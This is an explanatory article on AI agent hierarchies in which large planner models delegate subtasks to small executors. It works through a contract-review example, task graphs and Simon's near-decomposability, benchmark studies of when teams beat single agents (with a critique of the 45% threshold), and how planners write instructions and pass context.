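# Hierarchies of AI agents in which large planners delegate to small executors

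## What planners and executors are

In a hierarchy of AI agents, one agent, the planner, splits a task into parts, delegates them to other agents, the executors, and combines the results. Each executor does one part and reports back. Often the planner runs on a large, expensive model and the executors on small, cheap ones. Writers also call the planner an orchestrator, lead agent or main agent, and the executor a worker or subagent.

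This arrangement is already common in programming tools. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for delegation, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, identifies Toolformer and HuggingGPT as two early systems. In Toolformer, a model learned when to call outside software while writing. In HuggingGPT, a language model planned a task and sent the parts to specialist models. Today the planner usually delegates to another agent, which can take many steps before it answers.

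### Agents, tokens and context windows

A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text. It reads and writes in tokens, short runs of characters that are often a word or part of one, and companies price its use by the token. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides a prompt into a general instruction on how to behave, some account of the circumstances, and the task. A model on its own can only write, so developers give it tools. The model writes a call, such as a search with its search terms, the surrounding software runs the search, and the result can go into the next prompt.

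An agent is a language model that runs in a loop of this kind, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in symbols, here slightly simplified:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$ the model $\pi$ reads the history $h_t$, which starts with the task, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment $E$ (a file system, the web, a database) returns an observation $o_t$. The software appends the action and observation to the history for the next step. Weber uses "agent" more broadly, for any component that takes a prompt and gives a response, with or without tools. The narrower sense, a model that acts and observes in a loop, matters more for delegation because an executor has to look at what it finds before it can report anything useful.

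The history grows with each $\oplus$, which is a practical problem because a model can only take a limited amount of text, its context window, into account at one time. Windows have become large. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has one of a million tokens, according to Futurum Group's *Claude Fable 5 Is Most Consequential Where Software Is Built*. When a history outgrows the window, the software has to cut something. But a long history can cause trouble well before then. Ding and colleagues describe agents that pull in large chunks of text while exploring, then make worse decisions because the material they need is mixed in with so much that they don't need.

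### What makes a model "large"

People use "large" for models in three senses, which often go together and sometimes don't.

A model's size originally meant its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Companies that keep their models closed seldom publish this number, so outsiders often use price per token instead. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Price is an imperfect guide to size, because the same model costs twice as much in a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly.

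The remaining sense is reasoning effort, which is how much work a model does on a problem before it settles on an answer or an action. Users can often set it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, lists levels from low to max, and developers can choose one for each kind of executor. Higher effort can outweigh a difference between models, but it doesn't always. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that Fable 5 at lower effort often matched or beat earlier models at their highest effort. A "small" executor might therefore be a model with few parameters, a model with a low price, or a big model on a low effort setting.

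### Five ways to organise agents

A planner with executors is one of several ways to organize agents. Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, compared five arrangements that differ in which agents can send messages to which others.

| Form | Who talks to whom | Name in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent uses its tools and talks to no other agent | Single-agent |
| Independent agents, outputs merged | Each agent sends its output to a merging step; no agent hears from another | Independent |
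| Planner with executors | The planner talks to each executor; executors do not talk to each other | Centralized |
| Peers without a planner | Every agent can talk to every other | Decentralized |
| Planner plus peer contact | The planner talks to each executor, and some executors also talk to each other | Hybrid |

The single-agent baseline is the score one agent reaches on a task with the same tools as a team and a comparable budget. There is little reason to use a team that cannot beat it. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one history, so it doesn't lose information in messages between agents.

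Independent agents explore more widely but don't communicate with each other. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the merging step only joined the agents' outputs, without voting on them or comparing them, which isolates the effect of working in parallel. Other designers might add a vote.

A team with a planner works in rounds. If $n$ executors take up to $k$ steps each, and the planner runs $r$ rounds, the number of model calls grows in proportion to $r \times n \times k$. The executors in a round can work at the same time, so the elapsed time grows more slowly than the number of calls. All information passes through the planner, so the team can check results in one place, but the planner can also become a bottleneck.

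Peers can coordinate by debate, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, or through a shared store of notes. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes agents that read a shared database or document, act on what they find and write their findings back, with no coordinator. If one agent stops, the others continue. However, agents may investigate the same lead twice, or keep answering each other's notes without making progress until the budget runs out.

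The last form is a hierarchy in which the executors also communicate with each other. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent that delegates to teammates, which research, debug and build in parallel while coordinating among themselves.

A planner with executors differs from two similar designs in that a model decides how to divide the work. In a fixed workflow, a developer writes the sequence of steps in advance and a model fills in some of them. A router matches a request to one of several predefined tasks and calls the agent responsible. Weber distinguishes two kinds of system in which a model does divide the work. In a plain orchestrator-worker system, the central agent decomposes the task and hands it out. In a planner-executor system, the workers also return feedback, and the planner revises its plan and delegates again.

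A planner can also delegate to other planners. An agent in a middle layer is an executor to the planner above it and a planner to the agents below it. *What are hierarchical AI agents?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, compares the layers to executives, middle managers and staff, with directives going down and reports coming up. A planner's span is the number of agents that report directly to it. Depth is the number of layers of delegation between the original request and the agent that does the work.

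### One cycle, with 200 contracts

Suppose a manufacturer is about to be sold. Its legal department wants to know which of the company's 200 supplier contracts contain a clause that lets the supplier cancel if the company changes owners. The legal department is the principal, the person or organisation the system works for. A lawyer types the request and attaches the files.

The planner first makes a plan. It might open two or three contracts to see how they are laid out, then decide that every contract must be read, the findings compared, and a summary written last. The contracts can be read at the same time, but the summary has to wait until the readings are done. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), a paper on training planners, includes such dependencies in the plan, so each part starts once the parts it depends on have finished, and independent parts run in parallel.

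The planner then assigns the work. It makes each contract a subtask, a part small enough to give to a single executor, and writes a prompt specifying which file to open, what to look for and what to send back. If the available executors differ, the planner also has to choose among them. In *E$^3$-Orch*, it chooses using a profile of each executor's capabilities, cost and tools.

Each executor then runs its own loop on its own contract. It opens the file, searches for likely headings, reads the sections around them and perhaps follows a reference to an annex. When it finishes, it reports in a few lines whether it found the clause and, if so, the exact wording and page. The rest of what it read stays in its own context window, which the planner never sees.

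The planner checks the reports as they arrive, and most look fine. One executor claims to have found the clause but quotes a passage about insurance. Another does not have the master agreement that its contract refers to, so it passes the problem up instead of guessing. This is an escalation, in which a small agent hands a problem it cannot solve to a larger one. A third found nothing under "change of control" but mentions in passing that the supplier must consent before anyone transfers the contract to another company.

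Because of that remark, the planner rewrites its instruction and has executors reread the contracts that were reported as having no problems. Depending on how the sale works, a consent clause could do the same damage, and the first executors were not looking for one. The planner also sends the insurance passage back for another look and assigns the master agreement to a new executor. After this second round, it again considers whether to continue, decides it has enough, and combines the findings into a list of contracts for the lawyer, with the wording that makes each one risky.

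### Why divide the work, and what can go wrong

One reason for this arrangement is that small models cost less to run. Searching a single contract for a well-described clause is a narrower task than deciding what counts as risky. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin draws on experience at Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, to argue that few moments in a large task need the best available model. These are mostly the first division of the task, the design decisions and certain trade-offs. Once a strong planner has turned an ambiguous goal into explicit instructions, cheaper models only have to follow them.

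The other reason is that each part gets a fresh context window. An agent that read a hundred contracts in a row would reach the last with up to ninety-nine others still in its history, while an executor starts its contract with none of them. The planner receives only a few lines per contract, which leaves room in its own window for the overall question. The programmer Simon Willison considers this the main advantage of the simplest kind of subagent, which works while its parent waits, because the parent uses none of its own limited tokens on the search. Lin suspects that Cursor's teams of agents scale more because they save context than because they work in parallel, but this is a practitioner's hunch, and Lin reports no experiment that separates the two effects.

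Neither reason guarantees that delegation will help. Ding and colleagues tested eight models on 166 office-style tasks, with and without the option to delegate. Delegation generally raised the cost, but most of the open models (those whose weights anyone can download) completed more tasks in fewer steps. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse when they could delegate. Some of the delegation was unnecessary but still added to the cost.

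The more obvious of two standing worries is error. If an executor misreads its contract, the planner may copy the mistake into the answer, because it has not read that contract. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors were amplified 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for teams whose central planner checked results before combining them. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the record of tokens each team produced. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Central checking helped on both measures.

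A subtler worry is that the lawyer's intent gets lost. The lawyer wants to know which suppliers the company could lose in the sale. The planner turns this into an instruction about a clause, an executor turns the instruction into a search, and the planner gets back only what the search found. If the third executor hadn't mentioned the consent requirement, the lawyer would have received a list with contracts missing, even though every agent had done as instructed. Kim and colleagues use the term "coordination tax" for the underlying problem, which is that agents have to compress what they know into messages and some of it gets left out. Coordination overhead is the extra work this communication requires compared with using one agent. Anthropic warns that when findings must pass from one executor to another through the planner, details are often "lost or summarized away" after several handoffs.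 Lin compares the process to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code step by step into instructions for a machine. Unlike a compiler, which preserves the meaning at every step, a team of agents only probably preserves it.

### Roles are not sizes

An agent is a planner because of its position in the hierarchy, where it divides the work and receives the reports. It need not run on a larger model than its executors. Weber argues that the instructions in an agent's prompt determine what the agent is, and that the model processing them is in principle interchangeable.

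Planners and executors can run on the same model or on different ones. In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it, and a developer who wants a cheaper model must specify it, according to Anthropic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that all ran on a single model. At Cursor, Lin tried both arrangements on the same job, with GPT-5.5 as planner and worker in one run and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 directing the cheaper Composer 2.5 in another. The second is a mixed team, meaning its agents run on models of different size or capability.

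Of the two reasons for delegating, only cheap labour requires a mixed team, or at least executors on a lower effort setting. The legal department could run all its contract readers on the planner's own model, and each would still get a fresh context window, with an empty history and one contract to read, though at the planner's price per token.

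## Dividing a task, and which tasks divide well

A planner has to find parts of a task that executors can finish on their own, so before delegating anything it must work out which parts depend on which others. Executors reading separate contracts rarely need each other's results, but executors running one negotiation together would need them constantly.

### From a request to a graph

A plan of this kind is easiest to handle as a graph. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that reads the request and a description of each available agent, then writes a list of subtasks. Each subtask has a description, an assigned agent, inputs and outputs. The subtasks are the nodes of the graph, and an arrow runs from each subtask to any other that uses its output. The arrows can't form a loop, because the subtasks in it would wait for one another forever.

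The graph for the 200 supplier contracts starts at one node, where the planner opens a few contracts to learn their layout. Arrows lead from that node to 200 readings, one for each contract. An arrow leads from each reading to a node that compares the findings, and a last arrow leads to the summary. No arrow connects one reading to another, so the longest path includes only four of the graph's 203 nodes.

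The order of execution follows from the arrows, since a subtask can start as soon as its inputs are ready. If every subtask takes one unit of time, the total time $T$ has a lower limit:

$$T \ge \max\left(L, \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the number of subtasks, $L$ is the number on the longest path and $n$ is the number of executors. With 20 executors, the contract readings take ten batches and the whole job takes 13 units instead of 203. With 200 executors, the job takes four units, and adding more does not shorten it. If every subtask depends on the one before it, $L$ equals $W$ and extra executors save no time.

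In physical tasks, the state of the world determines which actions must come before others. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (Kawabe and Takano, 2026) uses language models to plan household chores for teams of robots. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which hold afterwards. A robot can pick up a cup only if they are in the same place, so the robot has to move there first. Different robots can do two actions at the same time if neither action has to come first.

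The planner also chooses how finely to divide the task. Each executor could read ten contracts instead of one, which would mean fewer prompts to write but a longer history for each executor. In work by He and colleagues, users can adjust this by hand. They can split a node of the plan into two that run in sequence, or merge several nodes into one, provided the new node keeps the same inputs from the rest of the plan and the same outputs to it.

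### Replanning when a part fails

When a subtask fails, the planner can repair that part or rethink how it divided the task. Repairing one part takes little work, but it only succeeds if the fault is in that part.

Kawabe and Takano left this choice to the agents. Executors at the bottom of their hierarchy translate a chore into a formal problem, which a conventional planning program then tries to solve. If the program finds no valid sequence of actions, the executor decides whether to revise its own work or pass the problem to its parent. The parent has the same choice, so a problem can reach the top of the hierarchy. The cycle repeats until every part has a valid plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

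He and colleagues let the user select the faulty part of the graph and have the planner rewrite only that part. The planner sees the selected nodes and the inputs and outputs they must preserve, but not the rest of the plan or the conversation so far. The researchers withheld this material because irrelevant details can lead the planner to break the required format. However, without it, the planner can't notice that the fault started elsewhere.

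Both situations came up in the contract review. The executor that quoted a passage about insurance had made a local mistake, which a second reading of that contract could fix. The error with the consent clause came from the planner, which had told all 200 executors to look for the wrong thing, so rereading a contract under the same instruction would not have fixed it.

### Nearly decomposable problems

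The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave a general account of why some problems split cleanly in a 1962 paper, *The Architecture of Complexity*. Many complex systems, Simon argued, consist of parts that interact strongly inside themselves and only weakly with each other. Simon called them nearly decomposable. For a system with two parts, a table of how strongly each element affects every other element looks like this:

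$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & \varepsilon_{12} \\ \varepsilon_{21} & A_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The blocks $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold large numbers for the interactions within each part, and the blocks marked $\varepsilon$ hold small numbers for the interactions between parts. In Simon's example of heat in a building, temperatures inside a room even out quickly, while heat passes slowly through the walls. Over a short time you can ignore the other rooms, and over a longer time only their average temperatures matter.

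The contracts fit this description well. Page 3 of a contract strongly affects what an executor should look for on page 30, but has almost no bearing on the next contract. The exceptions are a master agreement that several contracts share, and a discovery such as the consent clause, which changes what every executor should look for. Such a discovery fits in one sentence, so the planner can relay it to the other executors without losing much.

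Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and whose unfinished assemblies fall apart whenever the phone rings. One builds each watch in a single run, while the other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the current one. Simon calculated that with a 1% chance of interruption at each step, the watchmaker without subassemblies would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. Similarly, when an executor fails on one contract, the team loses only that reading. A tightly connected task has no such stable pieces to preserve when a step fails.

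### Testing teams on six benchmarks

The largest controlled test of which tasks divide well is the Google and MIT study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The first version covered 180 configurations, and the published version covers 260. Each configuration pairs a model and a benchmark with one of the five arrangements described earlier.

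The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three from each, and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers tested all nine on four benchmarks, but only eight on two benchmarks they added later, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then.

All agents in a configuration ran on the same model, except in a small side experiment with mixed teams. A typical team had three executors. Under a planner, they worked for up to five rounds, and each executor could take up to three steps per round. A single agent could take up to ten steps. The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the reasoning tokens at an average of about 4,800 per attempt for both a team and a single agent.

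| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Planner with executors | Relative change | Range over all four team types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for an entry-level analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Routine office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | −11% to +6% |
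| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | −19% to +2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. In percentage points, the gain on Finance-Agent (28) and the loss on PlanCraft (29) are almost the same size. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, the change was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%. So using a team has almost no consistent effect on its own, and whether it does better than one agent depends largely on the task.

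### Why financial research splits and crafting does not

Kim and colleagues looked at the step-by-step records of both extremes. One PlanCraft task is to make a diorite wall, which takes a single agent three steps: looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid, and crafting the wall.

The team with a planner split this task into three jobs. One executor researched the recipe, although a lookup is instant. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, the only necessary job. The messages between them used tokens that a single agent would have spent on the task.

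Longer recipes are even harder to divide. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* points out that each action changes the inventory that later actions depend on. An executor that plans its part from an old inventory may plan to use blocks that are already gone. The task's graph is close to a single chain, and in Simon's terms the interactions between the parts are as strong as those within them.

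Finance-Agent questions, by contrast, divide into parts that can be researched separately. In the researchers' example, a single agent searched the web for news of a merger and found only superficial results, then skimmed the company filings and spent its next five steps following one lead after another. A team of agents instead assigned regulation and news to one executor, the filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and the planner combined their reports. The executors could work separately because what one found in the filings had little effect on how another should search the news. With the same budget, the team covered more material than the single agent.

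This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of examples that the researchers chose after seeing the scores. They tried to quantify it by scoring each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, but Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same. The researchers conclude that sequential dependence matters more than complexity in general, but sequential dependence was already one of the score's three components. Another was how badly teams had done on the benchmark, so the score can't serve as an independent prediction either. A better test would be to count the arrows in each task's graph before running any team.

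Kim and colleagues also suspected that tasks with many tools divide badly, since each agent's share of the budget may be too small to operate them all. The results in the table give this little support. With a planner, performance fell 1% on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, and 19% on Terminal-Bench, which has two. The researchers attribute the second result to Terminal-Bench having too few tools to justify a planner's overhead, which makes their theory hard to test.

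### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known claim is a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The reasoning is that a team always has to spend effort on coordination, and an agent that already solves most of the tasks leaves few failures for the team to fix.

The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations to predict the success rate. It has 20 coefficients, of which three matter here. With $a$ for the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and $b$ for the single-agent baseline, both in standard deviations from their averages, the relevant part is:

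$$\text{success} = \dots + 0.040\,a + 0.250\,b - 0.236\,ab$$

An increase in $a$ changes the predicted success rate by $0.040 - 0.236\,b$. The change is positive for small $b$ and reaches zero at $b = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a baseline of about 45%.

The position of the crossing point is very uncertain. The 95% interval around the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other coefficients were exactly right, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average baseline to almost 0.7 above it.

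The weak evidence for the product term $ab$ is a bigger problem, because without that term there would be no threshold. Its p-value in the plain regression is 0.004. But the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers recalculated the uncertainty with each benchmark as one cluster, the p-value rose to 0.105. A separate correction for testing 19 coefficients at once gave 0.084. Both corrected values are above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

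Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the saturation effect their most robust finding, and cite corrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.018. Those values belong to the term $0.250\,b$, whose positive coefficient means that teams score higher where a single agent scores higher, as expected. It doesn't imply that teams stop helping at any point.

The better evidence for the rule comes from two benchmarks that the researchers added after first proposing the threshold. They compared each model's best result among the four team types with its result working alone. The rule correctly predicted whether the team would do better or worse in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was GPT-5, which scored 65% alone and 70% in a team of peers on SWE-bench Verified.

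If we count only teams with a planner, the rule correctly predicts the results for all eight models on SWE-bench Verified, but not on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. Every model had the same tasks, so the nature of the task can't explain why some gained and others lost. On Terminal-Bench, six models scored below 45% alone, so all six should have gained, but two gained, two lost and two stayed the same.

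Each comparison used 20 tasks, so a single task moves a score by five points, and the researchers estimate the uncertainty at about 20 points either way. The averages in the table are consistent with the Terminal-Bench result. Of the three benchmarks on which a single agent averaged below 45%, adding a planner raised the score a great deal on one, made no difference on another and lowered it on the third. A low single-agent score may leave room for a team to help, but only if the task can be divided.

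The regression also did poorly on newer models. Kim and colleagues report that it picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But when they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it recommended a planner with peer contact for all three, and other arrangements did better each time. The scores do fit the general idea of saturation. The two Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone and gained about 40% from the best team, while GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained 7%.

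### Later tests

The most direct test of the threshold so far did not support it. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared single agents with planner-led teams on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In each team, the planner spoke to the customer, one executor operated the database and another advised on company policy. In the main analysis, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and service, and tied in the other.

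In two combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help. Using a team instead lowered GPT-5 nano's score from 33% to 19% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 34% to 12%. Many conversations ended because the team reached its token limit, which was several times what a single agent typically used. Without a limit, the Flash-Lite team matched the single agent's score but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The GPT-5 nano team still scored ten points below its single agent.

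Yang and Shi also gave a single agent the same cycle of planning and review, under the same token limit, to test whether the extra planning or the division of work was to blame. With Flash-Lite, the single agent scored 36%, three times the team's score. This suggests that the division was to blame, but the team was at a disadvantage because its planner could not see the definitions of the tools that the database executor used. Only a quarter of the planner's orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Showing it the definitions raised the share to 72% in a very small trial, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment, so their result is stronger evidence against this particular team than against teams in general.

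It does fit the account of dependencies. A customer reveals the problem a little at a time, and each answer affects what the agent should do next, so a planner can't draw the dependency graph in advance.

Yang and Shi also identify a statistical trap in any comparison of a team's gain with the single agent's own score. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's. If the single agent gets lucky, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down by the same amount, so the two fall into a negative relationship even if capability has no effect. If $\beta$ is the true slope and $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, the measured slope tends towards:

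$$\lambda\beta - (1 - \lambda)$$

When luck accounts for a fifth of the variation and the true slope is zero, the measured slope is −0.2. The 16-case check by Kim and colleagues could have this bias, since luck's share isn't small with only 20 tasks per score. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's capability on the other two services. Their slope was still negative, at −0.41, but the interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, so they could not tell whether strong models really lose more from teamwork.

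Other comparisons at equal compute also favour single agents. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment that tested four models and five kinds of team on multi-step reasoning problems. At the same budget, a single agent was almost always best or tied for best. Teams outperformed single agents when the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, because dividing the work helped to separate relevant material from noise. Teams also helped weaker models more, which is consistent with the idea of saturation, if not with the exact figure. In programming, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that today's best agents "lose nearly half their capability" when two of them share the work.

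It is unclear how far all this applies to the systems of late 2026. Kim and colleagues got their main results with models from 2025 or earlier, which had probably had little practice working together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other. Such training could reduce the overhead of coordination. But better models also do more on their own, so by the saturation argument a team has less to add.

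The budgets were also tiny, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent's history seldom gets cluttered in so few tokens, so the experiment could barely detect the benefit of giving each executor a fresh context window. Yang and Shi note that the budgets matched only on average, and they describe no token limit for each attempt.

Teams of agents may make better use of larger budgets on tasks that divide well. *WybeCoder* (2026) presents a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. One version splits the work into subgoals for several agents. In tests with GPT-5, the system's developers measured how many model calls one copy could use before it became better to start a second, independent copy. The limit was about 22 calls for agents working in sequence and about 1,200 for the team with subgoals. Proofs may be unusually easy to divide, since a subgoal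 has an exact statement and an agent can often prove it without knowing how the others proved theirs.

According to Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Nobody could have predicted this from an experiment with three executors and a few thousand tokens. But the result alone doesn't show how much of the success came from dividing the problem and how much from the enormous amount of computing power. Separating the two would require a comparison with a single agent given the same total budget.

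## What the planner tells the executor

An executor normally doesn't receive the lawyer's request, the planner's reasoning or the other executors' work, so it can only use what the planner sends. The planner in turn receives only the executor's short report, so information can get lost in both directions.

### What goes down and what comes back

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, describe a system whose planner creates a new executor for every subtask by filling in four items:

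$$\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$$

The instruction $I$ sets the objective and the criteria for success. The context $C$ contains whatever the executor needs from earlier work. $T$ is the set of tools the executor may use, and $M$ is the model it runs on.

Systems differ a good deal in the context they give the executor. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a system that passes down the original task, the subtask's objective, descriptions of the larger parts of the task that contain it, and summaries of the results it depends on. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a team of agents translates a branch of mathematical physics into proofs that a computer can check. The planner can attach background notes, such as a style guide or a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples.

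A developer can also write part of the hand-over in advance by defining specialists, such as a financial analyst or a report writer, each with its own standing instructions and tools. Ding and colleagues found that specialists scored better than general-purpose executors on their index of delegation quality, though they compared the two with only one model.

For the way back, *RobotUse* (2026), which applies delegation to robots, gives a formula:

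$$H_{i+1} = H_i \oplus \left(g_i, \rho(h^{(i)})\right)$$

This has the same form as a single agent's loop, with a whole delegation in place of each action. $H_i$ is the planner's history, $g_i$ is the subgoal it gives the executor, and $h^{(i)}$ is the executor's own history. The function $\rho$ turns the executor's history into a report, and only the report enters the planner's history. In RobotUse, the report contains the outcome, the reason for it, a current image, and any unresolved issues.

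On command-line tasks, AOrchestra's executors return a more structured record that marks the subtask as done or partial and lists which steps worked and which steps failed and why. The planner can then tell the next executor what to repeat and what to avoid. A separate model also reads each executor's steps and summarises the main findings.

### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains how engineers learned to write such instructions. The system answers questions that need a lot of searching. Its planner ran on Claude Opus 4 and its executors on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

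The planner first works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context window, because the software cuts the history once it passes 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The planner then starts several executors, usually three to five at a time. Each one searches, judges what it finds, searches again and reports. The planner then decides whether to start more executors or stop. At the end, another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

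In early versions, the planner started 50 executors for simple questions. Executors kept searching for sources that didn't exist, or distracted one another with constant updates. The planner also wrote instructions that were too short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In response, one executor investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. All three had followed the instruction, but the planner hadn't specified which shortage the user meant or who should cover what.

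The engineers responded by changing the planner's prompt. Every instruction now had to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. The prompt also included rules for how much effort to spend:

| Type of question | Executors | Tool calls for each |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Comparing a few things directly | 2–4 | 10–15 |
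| Complex research | More than 10, with separate responsibilities | No fixed number |

Other rules covered how to search. Agents tended to start with long, specific queries that returned little, so the prompts told them to start broad and narrow down. Human testers noticed that the agents chose websites written to rank well in search engines over academic papers, so the engineers added advice on judging sources. These rules are plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how each one affected the results. The evidence for them is mostly the experience of engineers who watched the agents work.

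The finished team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test, a relative gain for which Anthropic doesn't give the two underlying scores. The test also included questions that are easy to divide among agents, such as naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the team split up the list.

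The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the hierarchy, because the team also used far more tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The company says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. A fairer test would give a single Opus 4 agent the same number of tokens, although one agent might not be able to use them all well in a single context window. The comparison also doesn't show whether Sonnet executors were a good choice, which would require testing an all-Opus team as well.

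### A bad and a good instruction

For the contract review, a planner might write this:

> Check contract 117 for change-of-control issues.

An executor could reasonably search for the phrase "change of control", find nothing, and report that there are no issues. A better instruction would be:

> The manufacturer is about to be sold, and its lawyers need to know which suppliers it could lose as a result. Read contract 117 and its annexes, and find any clause that lets the supplier cancel if the manufacturer changes owners. The heading is often "change of control", but the wording varies. Also report anything else in the contract that a sale could trigger. Use only the files in the contracts folder. Other executors are reading the other contracts, so don't open them unless this one refers to them. Don't judge how serious a clause is. Answer "found", "not found" or "unclear". Quote each relevant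 passage in full, with its page number, and list any document you needed but couldn't open. If the answer depends on a missing document, stop and say so.

The longer version covers Anthropic's four points and states when the executor should stop and report uncertainty, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises. The most useful addition is probably the first sentence, which gives the purpose of the search. The planner had no information about consent clauses when it wrote its original instruction, so it couldn't have named them. But an executor that has that purpose can recognise that a consent clause matters.

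The planner also shouldn't count on executors to ask about what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with incomplete instructions, found that agents complied less well when the constraints were unclear and seldom asked for clarification.

### How much context to pass

If a little background helps the executor, the planner could pass on its whole history. Ruan and colleagues tested this on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They compared executors given only an instruction, executors also given all of the planner's context, and executors given a selection of it chosen by the planner. All the executors used the same model, tools and standing prompt.

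The reported averages were 86% with no context, 84% with all of it and 96% with the selection. The experiment used only 50 of GAIA's 165 validation tasks, however, and the averages don't quite match the scores reported for each level of difficulty. Those scores only fit a sample of 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard tasks, which gives these results:

| Context passed | Easy tasks solved (of 19) | Medium (of 27) | Hard (of 4) | Total (of 50) | Reported average |
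|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 86% |
| All | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 84% |
| Planner's selection | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) | 96% |

By this count, executors given selected context solved four more tasks than those given either alternative. They may have solved every task that an alternative group solved, plus those four. Even then, if the choice of context made no difference, all four tasks would favor the same group one time in eight. The result gives only weak support for selecting context, and no sign of a benefit on hard tasks. It may also understate the value of context, because the standing prompt for GAIA included the original question, so even executors with "no context" probably saw the overall goal.

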